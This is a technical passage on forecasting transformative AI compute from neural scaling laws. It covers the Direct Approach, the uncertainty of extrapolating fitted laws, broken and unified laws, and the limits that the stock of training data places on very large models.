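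A forecaster can estimate compute without reference to the brain by choosing a target loss and using a scaling law to find the compute needed to reach it. Cotra considered a forecast of this general kind but rejected it because it was unclear which measure of performance to extrapolate. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett (2023) suggests a measure based on how hard it is to tell a model's writing from a person's. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed this into the Direct Approach at Epoch AI.

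The central assumption is that if no one can distinguish a model's work from an expert's, the model is as competent as the expert, since any defect would reveal which work was the model's. The reverse does not hold, because a model could be better than people and easy to recognize. The five-step method therefore gives a soft upper bound on the compute required.

1. Take the loss above the floor, A/N^α + B/D^β, as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This gap, called the KL divergence, is the average evidence per token, in nats, that a text comes from a person and not from the model.
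2. Work out how many tokens an ideal judge needs. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90 percent confidence needs net evidence of 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats, on average, so the number of tokens is about 1.76 divided by the gap.
3. Multiply by a slowdown factor, because human judges use evidence less well. Epoch AI's median is 53, with 70 percent of the probability between about 10 and 290.
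4. Choose how long the model must go undetected. Epoch AI uses the writing of scientific papers as the task, and gives an 80 percent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.
5. Find the smallest training compute at which the scaling law gives a small enough gap.

The original constants give Chinchilla a gap of 0.246 nats, so an ideal judge would need about 7 tokens and a typical human judge about 380. To last for 21,000 tokens, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, a model needs a gap of 0.0044 nats. For that gap, the original constants give 4 × 10^15 parameters, 5 × 10^18 tokens and 10^35 FLOP, while the re-fitted constants give 2 × 10^15 parameters, 2 × 10^16 tokens and 3 × 10^32 FLOP. The calculation doesn't use the size of the brain, but both models are larger than the brain-sized one.

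Barnett's central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, with a hard upper bound of 10^40. Epoch AI shifts its distribution towards lower values because the method gives an upper bound and runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It then adds projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. This gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57 percent probability by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its overall view.

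The answer is extremely sensitive to the slowdown factor and the required length, neither of which anyone had measured. With the original constants, the gap falls with compute C only as C^−0.154, so a requirement ten times stricter takes about three million times as much compute. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) tested the effect on the dates, starting from a version of the model with a median of 2033. Making the required text ten times longer moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones moved it to 2076.

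The target gap is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the irreducible loss, for which Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats, about seven times the gap in the example. When Convergence Analysis put Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fitted constants into another version of the model, the median compute fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. A more favourable scaling law brings this forecast forward because the target is a loss and the parameter count can change.

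Hoffmann and colleagues measured their law on general text, mostly from the internet, and scientific work may be harder to learn. A reader of Barnett's post also asked whether developers had already used most of the available scientific papers. If so, further training on other text could keep lowering the average loss without making the model better at science. Writing papers is also only part of research, so the method relies on the assumption that a model which produces convincing papers can also do the work behind them. Barnett thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting, but hoped it would still be a better foundation than existing models.

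*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* runs the Direct Approach model with tournament forecasters' predictions of algorithmic progress and spending. The result still implies transformative AI by 2070, though the same forecasters gave that outcome a probability of less than 20 percent.

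## What happens when a fitted law is extended by many orders of magnitude

Forecasts that start from the size of the brain or from a target loss use a scaling law far outside the range where anyone has measured it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models with up to 16 billion parameters, and a brain-sized model would have nearly 20,000 times as many.

### How a small error in the exponent grows

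Chinchilla, with 7 × 10^10 parameters and about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, is a convenient starting point. If the best parameter count grows as C^a, the compute-optimal budget for a model with N parameters is

C = 6 × 10^23 × (N / (7 × 10^10))^(1/a).

A brain-sized model has about 4,300 times as many parameters as Chinchilla. If the exponent a is 0.5, training compute grows as the square of the parameter count, reaching about 10^31 FLOP for a model of this size. The table gives the compute for slightly lower and higher exponents. Its last row uses the parameter count at the top of Cotra's range.

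| Parameters | FLOP if a = 0.45 | FLOP if a = 0.50 | FLOP if a = 0.55 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 2.9 |
| 10^13 | 3.7 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 7.4 |
| 3 × 10^14 | 7.1 × 10^31 | 1.1 × 10^31 | 2.4 × 10^30 | 29 |
| 10^17 | 2.9 × 10^37 | 1.2 × 10^36 | 9.3 × 10^34 | 310 |

For a brain-sized model, the three exponents correspond to about 130, 20 and 4.5 tokens per parameter.

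Taking logarithms shows why the range widens:

log C = log(6 × 10^23) + (1/a) × log(N / (7 × 10^10)).

A small error δ in the exponent a changes 1/a by about δ/a², or 4δ when a is near 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance in orders of magnitude, which is 3.6 for a brain-sized model, gives the error in the base-10 logarithm of the compute estimate. An error of 0.01 in a therefore changes the estimate by about 40 percent, and an error of 0.05 changes it roughly fivefold.

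The calculation treats Chinchilla as exactly optimal. In a real fit, the line is most certain in the middle of the measured runs. For a straight line through n points on logarithmic axes, the standard error of the prediction at x is

s × √(1/n + (x − m)² / S),

where s is the scatter of the points around the line, m is their average position and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. If the nine compute budgets of Hoffmann and colleagues' second approach were evenly spaced, the standard error at 10^31 FLOP would be about 13 times as large as in the middle of the range.

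Even that is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) plot a 90 percent band that widens with distance from the fitted runs, and they note that it holds only if both the loss floor and the power-law form are right. Many forecasts have no such band. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most methods for fitting scaling laws give only a single best estimate.

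The narrow interval from Hoffmann and colleagues' third approach is misleading. It puts the exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Extrapolating from Chinchilla to a brain-sized model, that range implies an uncertainty of only 4 percent in the compute required. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponent of 0.513 lowers the same estimate by a factor of about eight.

### Where Kaplan and colleagues' laws contradict each other

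The constants in fitted laws can show that the laws can't all hold at every scale. Kaplan and colleagues found such a contradiction between their compute and data laws. Under the compute law, the loss of the best model for a compute budget C falls as C^−0.050, and the amount of text used to train that model grows only as C^0.26. Under the data law, the lowest loss that any model can reach with D tokens falls as D^−0.095, which for this amount of text is C^−0.025. The compute law's exponent is twice as large, so the two laws must eventually cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

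Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing of the two lines at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The crossing is hard to locate because the lines are nearly parallel. Calculating it from their rounded published constants gives about 9 × 10^24 FLOP and 6 trillion parameters.

They also conjectured that if models cannot usefully grow past the crossing without far more data, they may have extracted all the reliable information in text by that point. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. This is close to Hoffmann and colleagues' irreducible loss of 1.69, but probably by coincidence, since the two groups used different text and tokens, and the corrected value of the irreducible loss is 1.82.

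The compute rule gives 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP for a brain-sized model, about 2,000 times the compute at the crossing. Anyone who applied the rule to such a model in 2020 was using it where its discoverers expected it to break down. The additive law cannot produce this kind of contradiction, because a single formula gives the loss for every combination of parameters and data, but it could still be wrong.

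### A bend in the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest compute budgets, which is another sign that the form may be wrong. They took the points with the lowest loss at each amount of compute, divided them into thirds and fitted a separate line to each third. The slopes differed, so small and large models gave different projections. They did not include this slowdown in their laws and suggested it for future work.

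A loss floor alone does not explain the bend. A floor would curve a plot of raw loss against compute, but under the additive law the best model size still follows an exact power law in compute. Either the additive law is wrong, or something distorted the runs, such as poor tuning of the smallest models. If the runs were distorted, the bend should fade as models grow.

A bend in the scaling law too slight to detect would still change the compute estimate for a brain-sized model. Suppose that the allocation exponent is 0.50 at Chinchilla's compute and falls by 0.01 with every tenfold increase. Across Hoffmann and colleagues' nine compute budgets, the exponent would change by less than 0.03, which is less than half the width of the range they estimated from those budgets (0.462 to 0.534). But a brain-sized model would need 4.6 × 10^31 FLOP, about four times as much as with a constant exponent.

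### Small errors near the loss floor

As models improve, the gap between their loss and the irreducible loss E becomes smaller than the uncertainty in E. For a compute-optimal brain-sized model, the gap is 0.008 nats, about a quarter of the standard error of E in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit.

The effect on compute can be very large. Consider two laws that give the loss of the best model for each compute budget:

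L = 1.82 + 0.156 × (C / (6 × 10^23))^(−0.178)

L = 1.79 + 0.186 × (C / (6 × 10^23))^(−0.163)

The first is close to Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, and the second has a floor one standard error lower and an exponent adjusted to match. Between 6 × 10^19 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, they differ by at most about 0.01 nats, so it would be hard to choose between them from training runs. The next table gives the compute each needs to reach a lower loss.

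| Target loss (nats) | First law (FLOP) | Second law (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 |
| 1.85 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 10 |
| 1.83 | 3.0 × 10^30 | 7.5 × 10^27 | 400 |
| 1.81 | Impossible | 5.2 × 10^29 | – |

The Direct Approach defines its target as a gap above the floor, which makes it less sensitive to this error. For a gap of 0.01 nats, the first law gives 3 × 10^30 FLOP and the second about 4 × 10^31. The order has reversed because the second law has a lower floor but approaches it more slowly.

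An error in the fitted loss floor, E, can affect a forecast that starts from a fixed parameter count, even though E does not appear in the condition for the best split between parameters and data. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that such an error can distort the fitted exponents, which do determine the split.

### Laws with breaks

All the laws so far have a constant slope once the floor is subtracted. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the single line with several lines that join smoothly. With one break, their formula is

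y = E + b × x^(−c_0) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c_1 × f).

Here y is a loss or error rate, and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute, parameters or data. E is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c_0 is the first slope. The break is at d, c_1 is the change in slope there, and f is the width of the transition. When x is far below d, the bracketed term is nearly 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c_0. When x is far above d, the bracketed term is close to (x/d)^(−c_1), so the exponent becomes c_0 + c_1. Each further break adds a bracketed term with its own d, c and f.

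This formula can describe curves that a plain power law cannot. If c_1 is negative enough, the error rises after the break, as in double descent, where performance gets worse over some range of model or dataset sizes before improving again. The formula can also describe a task on which models perform at chance up to a certain size and then improve quickly.

With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore left the largest runs out of the fit and tested whether each formula could predict them. Theirs was the most accurate on 69 percent of the image classification tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks, while the best of four older formulas was the most accurate on 14 percent and 10 percent. Many of the predictions extended only slightly beyond the fitted points, but some extended more than an order of magnitude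 beyond them, and in one set of tests more than 100,000 times beyond.

They then tested how far in advance a break can be predicted. They trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples, and averaged over a thousand runs at each size. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 examples. To predict the rest of the curve accurately, they needed results from training sets as large as 720 examples. Random variation between runs explains part of the gap between 415 and 720, so they repeated the exercise with noiseless simulated data. They still needed points up to 415 examples, almost exactly at the break.

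Suppose the formula has excess loss falling as C^−0.15 up to a break at 10^28 FLOP and as C^−0.05 afterwards, with a gradual transition (f = 1). The break then multiplies the excess loss by (1 + C/10^28)^0.1. At 10^25 FLOP, this raises the excess loss by 0.01 percent, far less than the variation between two runs that differ only in their random starting points. At 10^31 FLOP, it doubles the excess loss. With a sharper transition (f = 0.1), the break is undetectable even at 10^27 FLOP. Caballero and colleagues conclude that no existing method can predict performance beyond a sharp break that lies far enough past the data.

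This does not mean that a break is likely. Some theories of the exponents predict a change in slope, and others predict none. But a confidence interval from a smooth law assumes that no break occurs, and a forecast for a brain-sized model extends across many orders of magnitude where one could.

### The unified law of 2026

The broken law has a single input, while a data forecast needs at least two. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended it to several inputs that change together, including parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. For two inputs, each break contributes a term of the form

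[1 + (x_1^(c_1) × x_2^(c_2) / d)^(1/f)]^(−f).

The break now occurs wherever x_1^(c_1) × x_2^(c_2) equals d, so its position in one input depends on the other. If the inputs are model size and training steps and both exponents are positive, a larger model reaches the break after fewer steps. Separate terms describe performance when one input alone limits it, and others describe the harm from overfitting or too high a learning rate. The additive law is the special case with no breaks and two limiting terms, one for parameters and one for data.

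The unified law made the most accurate predictions on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On a language task that used Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs, the typical error on the held-out losses was about 0.4 percent for the unified law and 1.7 percent for the additive law. This is further evidence that the additive form is only approximately right, as Videau and colleagues also concluded from other runs.

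The unified law is more flexible, but there is still a limit to what it can predict. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues trained networks on a puzzle in which 4 of 40 binary inputs determine the answer and the network has to discover which ones. For the first few hundred training steps, neither the loss nor the error rate visibly improved. The unified law predicted the later improvement, but in a noiseless simulation it could predict breaks only if some of the fitted points were close to each one. The extra constants are also a disadvantage when extrapolating far beyond the fitted runs, because many combinations of them can fit the same runs. The additive law, with five constants, already has this problem.

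### Tests of extrapolation

Despite these problems, developers have made accurate predictions over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a power law with a floor, fitted to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the developers predicted its final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, without using any results from the training run. The report calls the prediction highly accurate but gives no numerical error.

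*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used scaling laws to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, and fitted a rule in which the optimal number of tokens grows as C^0.53, where C is the compute budget. Extended to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the rule gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters. The final run used 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run, or 3.6 orders of magnitude more, although the paper describes its forecast of the model's test results as crossing more than four orders.

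The same rule also shows how sensitive such calculations are to the exponent. The formula printed in the paper, 0.29 × C^0.53, gives an optimal token count of 10.5 trillion. Raising the exponent to 0.538 would give the published 16.55 trillion.

More recent papers extrapolate less far but report their errors. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle collisions trained with at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained five more with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error in the predicted losses was 0.66 percent. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the losses of language models trained on new mixtures of good and poor text. These models had up to 7 billion parameters, more than four times as many as any model used in the fit. The average error was 0.15 percent and the largest was 0.96 percent.

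The table compares these distances with the distance to a brain-sized model, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP. The row for Porian and colleagues refers to their estimate of the best model size for Chinchilla's budget.

| Extrapolation | Quantity predicted | Orders of magnitude in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Loss on code | At least 4 | Accurate |
| GPT-4 | Success on programming problems | At least 3 | Mostly accurate |
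| Llama 3 405B | Accuracy on science questions | 3.6 | Slightly too low |
| *Predict before you train* | Loss | 2.1 | Within 0.7% |
| Porian and colleagues | Best model size | 4.3 | Within 15% of Chinchilla |
| Brain-sized model, from Llama 3's small runs | Data requirement | 9.0 | Untested |
| Brain-sized model, from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs | Data requirement | 9.6 | Untested |

Even if the laws have held up to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3 405B, training a brain-sized model would take 5.5 orders of magnitude more compute. Slow feedback would raise the training compute further, but it would not require extrapolating the data law any further, because the formula treats the horizon as a separate multiplier.

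The successful tests also mostly concern predictions of loss, but a biological forecast needs the best ratio of parameters to data. A developer who predicts the loss of one planned model needs the law to hold only along a single path, where parameters and data grow together in a fixed way. Testing the ratio at large scale would require training several large models of different sizes with the same compute, which few developers would pay for. Meta trained only one model at its final budget, so its result does not show whether a model with 200 or 800 billion parameters would have been better. Its researchers also found that the curves of loss against model size flatten as the budget grows, which makes the best size even harder to measure.

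Videau and colleagues' results are consistent with this difference. Near the compute-optimal ratio, a separate power law for each ratio predicted expensive runs with an average error of 0.77 percent, slightly better than their general formula. But a law fitted to a single ratio can't show which ratio is best. The additive law, which can be used to estimate the best ratio, had its largest errors in this region, at 3.47 percent.

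Accurate prediction also depends on how carefully developers tune the small runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of settings, such as learning rates, they tried at each size before keeping the best. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not obtain a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Small models are therefore more likely to be badly tuned, which makes their losses too high and the fitted improvement with size too steep.

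With good tuning, six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law for loss. This is more reassuring for predictions of loss than for the allocation exponent, which Pearce and Song found highly sensitive to the counting method. Lourie and colleagues advise against relying on numerical extrapolation alone, even with the best tuning, because it compounds small errors.

OpenAI and Meta also made extrapolation easier by designing their training methods to behave the same way at every size and using them for both the small and large runs. A brain-sized model would probably come years later, with a different architecture, data and training methods, any of which could change the fitted constants.

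### Why task performance is harder to predict

Forecasters care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and each small gain in the probability of the correct token lowers it a little. Many tests instead give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer is 20 tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p^20. When p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the loss on these tokens falls smoothly from 0.105 to 0.010 nats per token, but the score jumps from 12 to 82 percent. Zhao and Ren attribute some apparently sudden abilities to scoring rules of this kind. A test score can also reach its maximum while the loss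 is still falling.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict mainly because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers, while the loss depends only on the probability of the correct one. If a model's probability for the correct option rises from 5 to 10 percent and its probability for one wrong option rises from 4 to 12 percent, the loss falls but the model now picks the wrong option. To predict the score, one would have to predict how the probability of every wrong option changes with scale.

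Developers have had some success by first predicting a quantity that changes more smoothly. For GPT-4, OpenAI used a set of Python programming problems and modelled the average logarithm of the success rate, which behaves much like a loss. It fitted the trend to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems because smaller models almost never solved them, and a success rate near zero is difficult to estimate. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The method therefore worked for problems that small models could sometimes solve, but the problems they almost never solve matter more for forecasting new abilities.

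Meta forecast Llama 3 405B's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two steps. The researchers first fitted a straight-line relation between training compute and the log-probability of the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve from that log-probability to accuracy. For the second step, they added results from the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small training runs in the first step, so they extrapolated the curve less far than the line.

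Other tasks do not follow a stable trend. One that OpenAI tested, Hindsight Neglect, asks a model to judge whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones were less accurate, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. People have not done much better at predicting test scores. In March 2022, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exams, already above the 63.4 percent that 73 competitive forecasters were predicting, on average, for the best model of June 2023.

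Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ, an encouraging result that Lourie and colleagues also cite. A forecaster could then predict loss from compute and separately measure how ability depends on loss. For a brain-sized model, the second step is the harder one. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with the parameters and data of Llama 3 405B would be about 0.075 nats above the loss floor, and a compute-optimal brain-sized model 0.008. Any ability the brain-sized model gained from its greater scale would have to come from a fall in loss of less than 0.07 nats, under 4 percent of the total.

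## When the data a law calls for runs out

The additive law assumes training on each piece of text only once. At 20 tokens per parameter, a brain-sized model would need 6 × 10^15 tokens of fresh text, which is probably more than people have put online. A developer who runs short of text can repeat it, find other data or use more parameters, and each choice changes the training compute.

### The stock of human text

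Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate the amount of text on the web in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, with figures since updated to 2024). They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. At an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

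Much of the text on the web is of poor quality. "Will we run out of data?" estimates from filtering experiments that developers can train on 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. It also assumes that repeating the good text makes it worth 3 to 5 times as much. The two adjustments nearly cancel out and leave an effective stock of about 4 × 10^14 tokens. Near the middle of both ranges, this is about 100 trillion tokens of good text, repeated enough to be worth four times as much.

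Published training sets are still smaller than this. Qwen3 (2025) was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while the *Motif 3* (2026) report gives 12.5 trillion and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion.

| Quantity | Tokens | Share of 6 × 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam's training data | 2.4 × 10^13 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3's training data | 3.6 × 10^13 | 0.6% |
| Good text on the indexed web | 1 × 10^14 | 2% |
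| The same text with repeats | 4 × 10^14 | 7% |
| All text on the indexed web | 5.1 × 10^14 | 9% |
| Whole web, including private messages | 3.1 × 10^15 | 52% |

Even 5.2 × 10^15 tokens, the top of the 95 percent interval for the whole web, would not be enough. The shortage is much smaller under Cotra's data law, which calls for 6.5 × 10^14 samples for the same model, not much more than the indexed web holds.

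Villalobos and colleagues expected training sets to grow 2.4-fold a year from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and to reach the effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. A compute-optimal model trained on that whole stock would have about 2 × 10^13 parameters, a fifteenth as many as a brain-sized model, and would take 5 × 10^28 FLOP to train. Their trend implies about 58 trillion tokens for 2026, which is well above the published counts, but some of the largest models have no published count.

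Developers already repeat the text they value most. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion unique ones. Training used the computer code 2.3 times on average and the scientific and technical text 2.1 times, but only about 71 percent of the available multilingual web text.

### How much repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly text loses value when a model trains on it repeatedly. They trained over 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. The runs varied enough in tokens per parameter to pass Kricheli and colleagues' test for a well-designed set of runs.

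In one comparison, models of the same size were trained on the same total number of tokens but different amounts of unique text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

To describe the decline, they assumed that every pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate as

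D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes over them after the first. The effective data, D', replaces D in the additive law. It is the amount of fresh text that would lower the loss as much as the repeated text does. When R is small, D' is close to U × (1 + R), so repeated text is almost as good as new. As R grows, D' approaches U × (1 + R*), and further passes add almost nothing. The fitted value of R* is 15.4, which puts this limit at 16.4 × U.

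The next table applies the formula to a brain-sized model with 100 trillion tokens of good text.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Value of the last pass | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^14 | 100% | 1.8 × 10^29 |
| 4 | 4 × 10^14 | 3.7 × 10^14 | 85% | 7.2 × 10^29 |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 39% | 2.9 × 10^30 |
| 60 | 6 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 2% | 1.1 × 10^31 |

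Sixty passes over the data use all the compute that Chinchilla's ratio implies but supply only about a quarter of the effective data. If all 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web were good enough to use, about 20 passes over them would be worth 6 × 10^15 fresh tokens but would take 1.7 times the compute. With fewer than about 370 trillion unique tokens, no number of passes would be worth that many fresh tokens.

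### When repetition does harm

The effective-data formula is too optimistic for large models because it doesn't account for overfitting, which can raise the loss when a model makes another pass over the data. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs but excluded most of those runs from the fit, reasoning that a developer could stop training earlier.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead kept the additive law, with repeats counted in D, and added a penalty for overfitting:

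L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U.

In this formula, repetition does more harm when the model is large relative to the amount of unique text. The formula was fitted to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes over the data. It explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among runs that repeated data, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data formula.

The penalty also helps explain why four passes seemed almost harmless. The fitted P is 0.023, and Muennighoff and colleagues' model had 0.2 parameters per unique token, so three extra passes should add about 0.014 nats, close to the measured 0.5 percent. A brain-sized model with 100 trillion unique tokens has 3 parameters per token, so the same three passes would add 0.2 nats, and 59 extra passes would add 4. Lovelace and colleagues trained models with such ratios, but all were far smaller, so these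 figures are only a reason for caution in applying the four-pass rule to a model that is very large for its data.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, independently found that the cost of repetition depends on almost the same quantity, R × N/U. They compared each repeated run with measured runs on fresh text, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as new text. They also estimated how many passes a model can make before its repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

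passes = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24.

At 20 tokens per parameter, this gives 5.5 passes over the data. A brain-sized model limited to that many passes would still need 1.1 × 10^15 unique tokens, about eleven times the amount of good text on the indexed web.

Chai and Xiong found that training on one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next can raise the loss considerably, even when the total number of passes is the same. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that scarce text can be repeated many more times if the model also trains on plenty of general text. This finding supports Beam's approach of repeating code more often than web pages, but it doesn't help when general text is also scarce.

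### Using more parameters in place of data

When text is scarce, the best number of tokens per parameter falls. With fresh text, the compute-optimal split is the point where 1 percent more data lowers the loss as much as 1 percent more parameters. With repeated text, 1 percent more tokens adds less than 1 percent to the effective data. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, it adds 0.88 percent after four passes and 0.57 percent after sixteen. If s is this percentage, the condition for the best split becomes

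α × A/N^α = s × β × B/D'^β.

A smaller s makes extra tokens less useful, so more of the compute should go to parameters. In Chai and Xiong's fit, the best ratio falls from about 25 tokens per parameter with fresh text to between 16 and 24 with repeated text.

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, putting most extra compute into more passes. They assumed that parameters lose value when a model is large for its data, and in their fit parameters lost value faster than repeated text did. Lovelace and colleagues traced this result to the underlying additive law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs instead of their own. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the law to the Muennighoff runs, parameters no longer lost value and the recommendation reversed.

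They also tested the two recommendations directly, with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 passes over the data had a loss about 0.09 nats lower than one with 950 million parameters trained for 7 passes. This test is better evidence than either fit, although the models were small.

### Fixed data and unlimited compute

The shift towards parameters is much larger when compute is unlimited. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go when a developer has only 200 million tokens but can use any amount of compute. They consider this a realistic long-run problem because web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining has grown fourfold.

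At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens would suit a model with 10 million parameters. With the usual training settings, the loss kept falling up to 600 million parameters, but a model with 1.4 billion did worse. Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update and so makes memorising harder. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount. The loss then fell steadily up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the size that Chinchilla's ratio gives.

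They gained more by averaging the predictions of several models trained from different random starting points, a method called ensembling. The table gives the lowest loss they estimate for each method and how many times as much text the usual settings would need to match it.

| Method | Lowest loss (nats) | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | 1 |
| More weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.3 |
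| Ensembles of unlimited number and size | 3.17 | 5.2 |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data. Training each model on the text about 16 times takes about 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, over two thousand times as much as training a compute-optimal model on the same text once.

The finished model can be smaller than this. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. This process, called distillation, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. Training can therefore require many more parameters than running the finished model does, whereas the biological anchors formula uses one parameter count for both.

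The gains were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest they would continue. If a fivefold gain held for the whole web, the effective stock of 4 × 10^14 tokens would be equivalent to about 2 × 10^15, still a third of what Chinchilla's ratio gives for a brain-sized model. But people learn from far less data, so better methods might reduce the requirement further.

The additive law works poorly when data is this scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of text matters more to large models than the law predicts, as Videau and colleagues had found in other runs. Their alternative formula, which links the effects of parameters and data, fitted better. They also showed that hiding random parts of the input during training helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, even with strong weight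 decay.

### Other sources of data

Villalobos and colleagues convert the web's images into about 300 trillion tokens and its video into 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the indexed web gives 2.2 × 10^15 tokens, about a third of the requirement. The conversion gives little indication of how useful these tokens are, and the exponents for images and video differ from those for text, so Chinchilla's ratio may not apply.

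Private messages and closed platforms contain perhaps another 2 × 10^15 tokens. Using them would seriously violate people's privacy, and no single company holds them all.

Code is a better substitute for ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's 84 billion training tokens with Python code, and its average score on 19 language tasks did not fall. They suggest that doubling the data with code and then training on all of it four times could provide about eight times as much useful data. Beam's training data is already 35 percent code, so it may already have much of this gain.

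Language models can also write training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports tests of such text with models of 1 billion parameters. A data law fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens accurately predicted the loss at 200 billion, both for synthetic text and for mixtures of synthetic and web text. On their own, rewritten web pages and generated questions and answers were not significantly better than ordinary web text, but mixing them with web text helped substantially.

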